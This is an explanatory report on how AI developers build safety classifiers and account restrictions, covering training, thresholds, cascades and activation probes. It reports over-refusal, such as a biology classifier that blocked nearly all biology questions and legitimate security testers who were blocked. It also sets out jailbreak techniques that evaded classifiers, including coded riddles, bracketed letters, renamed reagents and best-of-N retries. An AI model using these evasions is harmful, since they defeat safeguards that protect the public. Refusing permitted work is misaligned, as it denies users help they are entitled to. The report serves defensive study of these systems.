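# Safety classifiers on AI inputs and outputs, and account restrictions after repeated flags

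## What are safety classifiers and account restrictions, and what are they for?

Safety classifiers are automated systems that check whether the text people send to an AI model, or the text it sends back, falls in a category the provider restricts, such as instructions for growing a pathogen or code for breaking into a computer. When a classifier finds such text, the provider can block the exchange, pass the request to a weaker model, or just keep a record, known as a flag. Account restrictions apply to a user or an organisation instead of a single request. They range from warnings and tighter filters to loss of access to certain models, suspension and a ban, and are often based on flags that have built up over time. The two companies that publish the most about these systems are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

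Suppose a security tester hired to look for holes in a company's software finds a flaw and wants to know whether an attacker could use it. The tester asks Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, for an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable and has trained them to catch exploits, among other things. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which answers instead. The tester gets a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the tester changes it back. Opus has its own safeguards, so the second attempt may fail too.

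If Anthropic's systems judge that a chat on a consumer account violates its Usage Policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Some switches to a weaker model may not count as violations, since Anthropic sets the Fable classifiers to catch many requests that it thinks are probably harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a more direct link between flags and accounts. A flag on a coding session triggers a closer automated analysis, with human review for some high-risk cases, and the company tracks each account's risk over time through strikes. People who test software professionally could collect many flags in their normal work.

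### Four layers

The tester's request passed through, or could have passed through, four kinds of safeguard. They work from different evidence.

One safeguard is the model's own training. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. The model can consider the whole conversation, including whatever the tester has said about the job. But the user is talking directly to the system that has to refuse, and can try a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets the model to answer anyway. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of practice among the large AI developers, describes the usual forms, in which the user rewords the request, splits it into steps, or sets it in another context.

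Classifiers act during a conversation. They check the user's message and the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads. Some also check the answer as the model produces it, which provides evidence that isn't available when the request arrives. But classifiers have to be fast and use little compute because they run on every exchange, and they mostly assess the current exchange rather than the user's earlier ones.

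Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that offline classifiers, which analyse stored conversations later, can outperform real-time ones because they face looser limits on time and computing power. They can also analyse many conversations together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, introduced a technique for this that uses a model to summarise each interaction and then analyses the summaries as a group. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that this may reveal an automated propaganda campaign even when every post in it looks ordinary. Later analysis can also help detect theft of a customer's login details, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes as hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. However, later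 analysis cannot take back an answer, and it requires somebody to store the conversations, for 30 days in the case of Anthropic's most capable models. Many banks and hospitals would prefer that nobody store them.

Account enforcement uses the user's record and, where the user has supplied it, proof of identity to decide whether to restrict future use. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its Usage Policy among the reasons for a ban. Even without a ban, an account's record can change how the other layers behave. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules. OpenAI has gone further and trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The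 layers are therefore not fully independent, and two people can send the same words and get different answers because of what each of them sent before.

### Why add classifiers to a model that already refuses?

Safety classifiers and account restrictions are needed mostly because models trained to refuse harmful requests can still be jailbroken. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. That is a large gain, but about one request in twelve still got past Astra's training.

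Classifiers can stop much of what training lets through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of jailbreaks on a Claude model with and without classifiers. The model refused 14 percent of the attempts on its own and more than 95 percent with the classifiers. Prepared attacks are easier to stop than a person who adapts, but people struggled too. In a public contest that Anthropic held on an early version, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. The classifiers made misuse require time and skill, which is probably a more realistic goal than making it impossible.

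Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up. The protection therefore depends on the holes being in different places. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because the team made its classifiers by fine-tuning Claude models, and a disguise that gets past one Claude model may get past another. Checking the output helps because the dangerous instructions still have to appear in the answer, however the user tricked the model. The team also trained its input classifier to block requests for encoded answers, which could hide those instructions.

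A company can also change a classifier without retraining the main model. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report says the company can often adjust its classifiers to close a gap within one to ten days. Repeatedly patching the main model's own behaviour can make it so cautious that it turns away ordinary medical questions, a known side effect that the Frontier Model Forum calls over-refusal.

In June 2026 Anthropic had to train a new classifier quickly after Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everybody. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but also flags more harmless requests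 during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the added disruption for ordinary programmers probably brought little direct security benefit.

Safeguards also serve a commercial purpose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and at launch it gave Mythos, which has fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners. Without safeguards it trusted, Anthropic would have had to either release the model's dangerous abilities along with the rest or withhold the whole model.

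### Why keep count by account?

A user whom a classifier has blocked can try again. If each reworded request has an independent 1 percent chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of 300 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Attackers do use this approach. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent about ten hours on the safeguards around GPT-5.3-Codex and developed a jailbreak that worked on 78 percent of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request. Any one of those tries might pass for an odd question, but 200 of them in one account's history are hard to explain as innocent.

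Many harms also take a long series of steps. Anthropic's 2025 report assumes that an amateur trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and much of the knowledge they need is ordinary laboratory practice. OpenAI similarly thinks serious cyberattacks are better assessed as whole operations or campaigns than as single actions. On this view, the evidence of harm is in the sequence, so a system that judges one message at a time misses it.

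The argument has limits, and the companies acknowledge some of them. Anthropic is unsure whether an attacker could get a usable plan in one short session and carry it out alone. If so, restricting accounts after repeated flags would come too late. An attacker can also spread the steps over several accounts, which is why Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts as well. A spy would be expected to make a long run of alarming requests, but so would a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and says that its monitoring is likely to flag some important and valuable uses of the model.

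### Counting the mistakes

The terms for describing a classifier's errors are easiest to learn from a made-up example. A classifier checks 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The 50 harmless requests the classifier flagged are *false positives*, and the one harmful request it missed is a *false negative*. *Recall* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flagged, here 9 out of 10, or 90 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 9 out of 59, or about 15 percent. The *base rate* is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 1 percent.

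More than five out of six of this classifier's flags are wrong, even though it catches 90 percent of harmful requests and leaves 95 percent of harmless ones alone. This happens because harmless requests are so much more common. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and the classifier performed just as well on each kind, it would flag 90 harmful requests and about 45 harmless ones, and its precision would be about 67 percent. Interpreting a precision figure therefore requires knowing the base rate.

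A company can raise recall by flagging on weaker evidence, but this usually lowers precision. OpenAI and Anthropic both favor recall in the most dangerous areas. Anthropic blocks what it calls a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

The table also depends on knowing which requests are harmful. The text alone often doesn't show this, because the knowledge is *dual use*, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The same facts about a pathogen that help one person design a vaccine might help another make the disease worse. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work (such as fixing known bugs). High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and most of a penetration tester's daily work. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases in this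 category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It blocks this whole category on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.

The flag on the tester's request was a false positive in the sense used here, because the tester was innocent. But the classifier did what Anthropic built it to do, and a company that scores its classifiers against its own categories could count the block as correct. Published error rates may therefore leave out some of the blocks that users complain about.

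### What the companies restrict

The main restricted areas are biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, violence, and attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. For child sexual abuse material, Anthropic runs classifiers and also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known material. OpenAI has separate guidance on account suspensions for violence and for child sexual abuse material. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract reasoning and does not pass them to a weaker model to answer. It also restricts a narrow set of technical tasks in building frontier language models.

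The rest of this report focuses mostly on biology and cybersecurity, because classifiers most often catch legitimate work in those fields. Anthropic tells people who use Fable for security work to expect high fallback rates. It says that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates are lowest in three areas, including biology. But on the same page, it advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifiers stop a large fraction of dual-use questions. These two statements about biology are easiest to reconcile if Anthropic doesn't count a virologist's blocked question as a false positive.

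## How is a safety classifier built?

Developers start with a written document, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution, that describes in plain language which content the classifier should restrict and which it should allow. These rules determine whether blocking a virologist's question, for example, counts as a mistake. Developers use the rules to make a large set of labelled examples, train a language model on the examples, and choose the score at which the system blocks a message. Sharma and colleagues developed this method at Anthropic and published a detailed description in January 2025.

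### Writing the rules

The simplest example from Sharma and colleagues allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Their published constitution for chemical weapons is more detailed. Its harmful half covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also covers ways to evade export controls and suppliers' checks on orders.

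The harmless half is longer and includes fireworks, soap and high-school laboratory procedures. It also includes creating a bomb and hacking into hospitals, because this classifier is only meant to catch chemical weapons. Other entries include purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. These reuse the vocabulary of the harmful half, presumably so that the classifier doesn't learn to react to words like "purification" alone.

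The rules describing harmless content also help a classifier catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples based on these rules, and including the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40 percent. The team had limited how many harmless requests the classifiers could block. A classifier that confuses fireworks with nerve agents can stay within that limit only if its threshold for blocking is very high, and then it misses real attacks.

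### Making the examples

A new rule has no labelled conversations to train on, and genuine requests for nerve agents are rare, so Sharma and colleagues had a model write the examples. They used a helpful-only model, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The model wrote requests across the categories in the constitution, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them.

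Next, the team varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the background instructions that come before a conversation, and rewriting requests in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these changes. Each example keeps its label because its meaning stays the same. For instance, a question about purifying a nerve agent is still harmful in French or inside a role-play. In the team's tests, more kinds of variation, more training data, and a larger classifier generally improved the detection of attacks.

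Examples written to order differ from what people normally ask, so the team added ordinary, harmless requests. It collected these from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

Some labels will be wrong. Even a helpful-only model occasionally refuses, and if the refusal stays in the data labeled as a harmful answer, the classifier learns to treat refusals as harmful. The team used another model to filter out these refusals. The team also had a model invent new jailbreaks as extra training data, which helped an early version of the classifiers. They dropped this data from a later version because the supposedly benign examples were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier.

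### Training

The input classifier is a language model that receives the user's text together with a description of the task. The description ends with the words "The dialog was", and training teaches the model to complete them with the right verdict. The probability it gives to "harmful" can serve as a score, *p*. If the label *y* is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, known as binary cross-entropy:

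penalty(*y*, *p*) = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a harmful example, only the first term counts. The penalty is about 0.1 if the classifier gives the example a score of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the score is 0.1, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. For a harmless example, the two penalties are reversed.

An output classifier has a harder task because it has to judge an answer that the main model is still writing. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the full answer would turn out to be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens, with a score *p*ₜ after token *t*, the training objective is:

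loss = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum of penalty(*y*, *p*ₜ) for *t* = 1 to *T*

The next-token loss is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next word of a text, and λ sets its weight. The team included it as regularisation, to keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Over the first three quarters of training, *p*ₜ gradually changes from the score at one token to the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, because the system can't reverse a decision to stop an answer.

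The starting model also affects how good the classifier is. The team got the best classifiers from a Claude model that had been pretrained but had no safety training. A safety-trained model already has a notion of harm, for example that all talk of explosives is dangerous, which probably makes it harder for the model to learn a narrower rule.

### From score to decision

Developers turn scores into decisions by choosing a threshold τ, and the system blocks the text if *p* ≥ τ. Suppose a mustard recipe scores 0.02, an environmental chemist's question about how nerve agents break down in soil scores 0.60, and a request for instructions for making a nerve agent scores 0.97. A threshold of 0.9 blocks only the request for instructions, while a threshold of 0.5 also blocks the chemist's question.

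Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false positives. For example, the full system could refuse at most 0.5 percent more than the model alone on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and at most 5 percent more on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated a follow-up system's classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat.

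Changing the threshold is the quickest way to make a classifier stricter or looser because it doesn't require retraining, but it reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. In an early prototype, the team put robustness first in both the design and the thresholds, and the system refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic later greatly reduced refusals, partly by recalibrating the thresholds and expanding the list of harmless topics.

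### Where the line falls in cybersecurity

Rules on chemical weapons can forbid whole topics, because very few people have an innocent reason to make a nerve agent. But in cybersecurity, attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In July 2026, Anthropic published detailed examples of the four categories that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Reason for its place | Intended result |
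|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; bypassing antivirus software; sabotaging a water system | Helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal, or can do very great harm | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; escaping from a virtual machine; password attacks | Professionals do it daily, but it imitates an attack, and only the context shows whether it is legitimate | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
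| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | People use it more for defence than for attack | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; reverse engineering malware | Improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Some of these placements are debatable. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques for evading detection, but it prohibits them because they also appear often in real attacks. It prohibits debugging malware but treats reverse engineering it, which analysts do to understand an attack, as benign. Requests for either might include the same malicious code, so the classifier has to infer what the user wants to do with it.

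Finding vulnerabilities falls into more than one category. Anthropic wants to allow most of it, because defenders can only fix the flaws they know about. But it wants to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. This is a reasonable way to limit the advantage that Fable in particular gives attackers, but the rule is difficult to apply because the code doesn't show whether another model could find the flaw in it. The right label also changes as other models improve, so an example labeled correctly in July might be mislabeled by December.

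The categories don't cover everything that involves computers and crime. For example, the prohibited group includes phishing that delivers malware, but Anthropic excludes scams without malware from these classifiers. It uses separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics and considers others harmless.

### Revising a constitution

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost every question about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose a broad classifier because a precise one takes longer to build. Waiting for it would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

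The company then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution and adding carve-outs, which are detailed descriptions of harmless uses that the classifier should let through. Experts inside and outside Anthropic commented on the changes. The company made new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research while letting more of the other requests through. In August 2026 it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85 percent in its tests. It expected the largest improvement for everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

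The company had good reason to want expert comment. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule against helping people grow pathogens or isolate toxins would block both projects, though it would seem sensible to most readers. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design on Fable 5, so the August carve-outs do not cover this kind of work.

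Unlike a change of threshold, a better constitution can in principle reduce both kinds of mistake, because the classifier learns distinctions it didn't make before. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding the harmless topics that the previous version had wrongly blocked and retraining. Anthropic says that the new biology classifier is also better at telling benign and dual-use requests apart. However, the announcement doesn't include the rates at which the old and new versions miss harmful requests, so it's hard to tell how much of the 85 percent came from telling requests apart better and how much from blocking less.

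### Giving the policy to a reasoning model

The classifiers described so far never get the full constitution and have to infer its rules from the examples. The other main design gives a reasoning model the written policy along with the text to classify, and the model works out how the policy applies before it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download and run with their own policy. They use an approach that OpenAI developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on how a policy applied to a case.

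Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, includes a policy of this kind. The policy distinguishes requests for harmful content from benign mentions of a sensitive topic, such as in news or fiction. In its examples, asking how to build a pipe bomb is a violation, but asking about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history is not. A developer who disagrees with a line in the policy can rewrite it and run the model again.

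| | Classifier trained on examples | Model that reads the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | Make new examples, retrain and test | Edit the text and test |
| Speed | Fast, because it produces a score directly | Slower, because it reasons first |
| Cost | More in preparation, less per request | Less in preparation, more per request |
| Best suited to | Stable risks with many good examples | New or changing risks with few examples |
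| What reviewers can check | A score | A decision with written reasoning |

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared specialised safety classifiers with general-purpose models instructed to do the same job. The two groups caught harmful content about equally well, but the specialised classifiers were about five times faster. On average, Alibaba's trained classifier Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds to check a request, while gpt-oss-120b, the model from which OpenAI made the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, took 0.72 seconds.

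The designs' compute requirements are harder to compare. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their trained classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model, although Anthropic has since cut this sharply with activation probes and cascades. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16 percent of total compute in some of its launches. These percentages have different bases and come from different products, so they don't show which design would use less compute for the same traffic.

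Neither design is clearly more accurate. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests considering such a classifier for more complex risks. Sharma and colleagues found that their trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than a larger Claude model given written instructions, while refusing fewer ordinary requests. But they hadn't trained that larger model to apply policies, so the result doesn't show how a model like Safety Reasoner would have done.

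In a difficult internal test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. Safety Reasoner did best, with 52 percent correct, while the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got 46 percent. The report also warns that a model's written reasoning can include made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy, which makes it less useful for explaining a decision to someone whose request was blocked.

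Long policies make the speed problem worse, because the model has more rules to consider in the same short time. The method in *LPG* (2026) limits the reasoning to fixed stages. The model first identifies the user's intent, then selects the few rules that seem relevant and checks only those. This saves time, but the model could miss a violation if it doesn't select the right rule.

Companies can combine the two designs. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to find conversations on these topics and then has Safety Reasoner review them. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, much as Anthropic did with Fable's biology classifier. Because the policies are only text, OpenAI can change them faster than it could retrain a classifier.

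### Guard models, past and present

Outside the large AI companies, developers often use guard models, which are ready-made safety classifiers that can run alongside any language model. Guard models developed from simpler systems such as OpenAI's 2022 moderation model, which learned from examples that people had labelled under a fixed policy. Sharma and colleagues note that its developers also used synthetic data. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, was a language model adapted to check both requests and answers against a list of harm categories.

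*Opir* (2026) describes several later classifiers that built on these ideas, including NVIDIA's Aegis, which started as a version of Llama Guard with 13 risk categories, and PolyGuard, whose developers trained it on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. The original moderation model and the first Llama Guard are now mainly of historical interest.

As of 2026, Qwen3Guard has the strongest results among open-weight guard models for text. Waibl and colleagues found that its largest version caught 94.9 percent of harmful requests and flagged no harmless ones. PolyGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian each caught about 93 percent. The test left out borderline requests, so these figures are probably higher than the models would achieve in ordinary use. It also left out Anthropic's classifiers, which other companies can't install in their own systems.

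*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) also ranked a version of Qwen3Guard first out of 14 models. It caught 84 percent of unsafe texts, compared with 33 percent for Llama Guard 4 and 25 percent for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. The low score for gpt-oss-safeguard may be due more to the test than to the model. *PAM* (2025) gives the same model an average score of 0.81 out of 1 across seven other benchmarks, and a policy-reading model's performance depends on the policy it receives.

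General-purpose models can perform about as well as guard models. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b and a small model from the French company Mistral caught about as many harmful requests as Qwen3Guard, with slightly more false positives. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which also tests other kinds of media, two of the top three systems were general-purpose models. Some newer guard models include features of the policy-reading design. YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026 and trained on 2.8 million examples, can explain its decisions and accept custom risk categories, according to *TRACE* (2026).

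### When experts disagree

All of these systems depend on someone deciding which examples are harmful, and competent people will disagree about borderline requests. A penetration tester may consider antivirus evasion a normal part of the job, while a colleague who responds to ransomware attacks may want no AI model to help with it. The two could label the same request differently even if they agreed on every fact about it.

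When experts disagree about whether a request is harmful and the training data includes all their labels, the classifier's best score is the share of experts who label it harmful. Suppose 60 percent would label a certain kind of request harmful. The average penalty for a score of *p* is then −[0.6 log *p* + 0.4 log(1 − *p*)], which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks every such request, and 40 percent of the experts would call each block a false positive. With a threshold of 0.7, it blocks none of them, and the other 60 percent would call each one a miss. If the developers keep only the majority label, the score moves towards 1 and the disagreement disappears from the data.

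Developers can also give borderline cases a separate label. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts controversial text as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. Harsh and colleagues found that counting controversial text as unsafe rather than safe raised recall from 47 to 84 percent, lowered precision from 89 to 69 percent, and moved the model from tenth place to first in their ranking.

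The labels used for testing have the same problem. Much of the benchmark that Harsh and colleagues used consists of texts scored automatically for toxicity from 0 to 1, and they counted a text as unsafe if it scored above 0.5. They also tried other cutoffs, and going from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of the whole benchmark that counted as unsafe from 91 to 25 percent. Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 97 to 34 percent, although the texts and the model's answers stayed the same.

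Anthropic's method avoids some of this inconsistency because each example gets its label from the rule it was written to illustrate, not from a vote. But when experts disagree, Anthropic still has to choose between them when it writes the constitution, and the classifier then applies that choice to everyone.

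## How do classifiers check a conversation while it is happening?

A classifier has to score a live conversation while the user waits. Chat systems stream their answers, showing each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Anthropic and OpenAI check the answer as it grows and cut it off if a score passes the threshold. Holding back the whole answer until a classifier had checked it would leave the user looking at a blank screen for as long as the model took to write.

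### From request to answer

A classifier scores the request when it arrives, and if the score is high enough, the model never starts an answer. Otherwise, checking continues while the model writes the answer. In the first generation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a separate output classifier did this later check using only the answer.

When the system stops an answer partway, the user may already have some of it. A classifier that waits for more evidence will make fewer mistakes but let more text through. This matters little when a twenty-step procedure is stopped after the second step, but more when the dangerous part is one short fact, such as the name of a missing ingredient. Streaming checks are therefore probably better at blocking long instructions than short answers.

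While testing the system they describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifier could also work as jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifier was.

### Why an answer can look harmless on its own

An output classifier that doesn't see the user's question can miss an answer written in coded language. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with hydrochloric acid, a common chemical standing in for a more dangerous one. The attacker asks the model to solve a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", with clues that point to hydrogen and salt. The model replies with advice on collecting sun's fire in a glass vessel and slowly adding sea's gift. On its own, the reply looks like poetry, but anyone who has the clues can follow it as a procedure. Anthropic reports that attackers in real tests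 got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

Attackers can also hide a question by scattering its words among the functions of a computer program, then asking the model to put the words together and reply with brackets between all the letters. The input classifier gets what looks like ordinary code, and the output classifier gets letters separated by brackets.

These disguises make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 32.3 and 49 percent under two attacks that used such disguises. The size of the gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's accuracy even less.

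Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request when it arrives and then checks it together with the growing answer, a batch of tokens at a time. The system stores its work on the request so it doesn't reprocess it for every batch. The classifier didn't need special training, because the team ran an ordinary input classifier on both sides of the conversation.

The exchange classifier needed about 50 percent more compute than the older pair of classifiers. This increase is relative to the safeguards' compute, not the main model's. The older output classifier was a small model, while the new classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and had to process every answer.

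Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack both systems. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. That is less than half the rate, but the numbers are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five.

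### Checking everything cheaply

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

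If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a fraction *f* of the traffic, then:

average cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Suppose the first stage uses 1 percent of the main model's compute and passes on 5 percent of exchanges to a second stage that uses 50 percent of the main model's compute. The average is 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.5%. Running the second stage on every exchange would use 50 percent, about fourteen times as much. The reduction depends heavily on how selective the first stage is. If it passed on 20 percent of exchanges, the average would rise to 11 percent.

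The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built fits this formula well. Its first stage read all traffic, using about a third as much compute as the second stage would have, and passed on roughly 10 percent. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for about 77 percent of it, which is the share the team reports. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. However, a newer and more efficient second-stage model would have cut compute threefold without any cascade, so the cascade contributed less than a factor of two.

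A cascade also has the weakness that the second stage never checks a harmful exchange if the first stage misses it. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal collection. Paid attackers found high-risk jailbreaks at about the same rate as against the exchange classifier, and none of their jailbreaks got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks that did, but only with automated tools and a lot of effort.

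### Reading the model's activations

To make the first stage cheaper, the team reused work that the main model had already done. As a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, known as activations, which the next layer uses. An activation probe takes these numbers and calculates a score from them. It is much simpler than a language model. The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results:

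*z*ₜ = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations at token *t*, the *w*s are the weights, and *b* is a constant. A logistic function then turns the sum, which can be any number, into a probability of harm between 0 and 1:

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₜ))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The team got the best results when the probe used every layer, and it needed so little computation that there was little reason to leave any out.

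### Smoothing the scores

A probe that gives a score at every token has thousands of chances to make a mistake in one long answer. A single odd token could push the score over the threshold and stop a harmless reply. The probe therefore averages its sums over the last *M* tokens during training:

average *z*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*

The team found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose 15 of those tokens each have a sum of −4 and one has a sum of 8. Without smoothing, the token with the sum of 8 would get a probability above 0.999. With smoothing, the average over the window is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04, so the answer continues.

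Smoothing makes the probe slower to react. If an answer turns harmful and the sums jump from −4 to 3, the 16-token average stays below zero until the tenth harmful token. By then, the user could have received a short phrase, but only a small part of a procedure.

In live use, the system keeps an exponential moving average instead:

*s*ₜ = *β* × *s*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*) × *z*ₜ

The constant *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old tokens lose their influence. This has nearly the same effect, but the system only has to store one number from one token to the next instead of the last 16.

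### Training a probe on half-finished answers

The training labels cause another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same paragraph about laboratory glassware, but one then explains how to make a nerve agent and the other how to wash a flask. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, even though that paragraph is harmless, because half of the examples that begin this way are labelled "harmful".

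Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The weight of each token is:

weight at *t* = exp(average *z*ₜ) / the sum of exp(average *z*) over all tokens

The training loss is the sum of the usual penalties, each multiplied by its weight. In the nerve-agent exchange, the glassware paragraph gets almost no weight, so it adds little to the loss if the probe labels it harmless. In the flask exchange, a confident mistake gets a lot of weight. This suits a streaming system, where a single false alarm is enough to end the answer.

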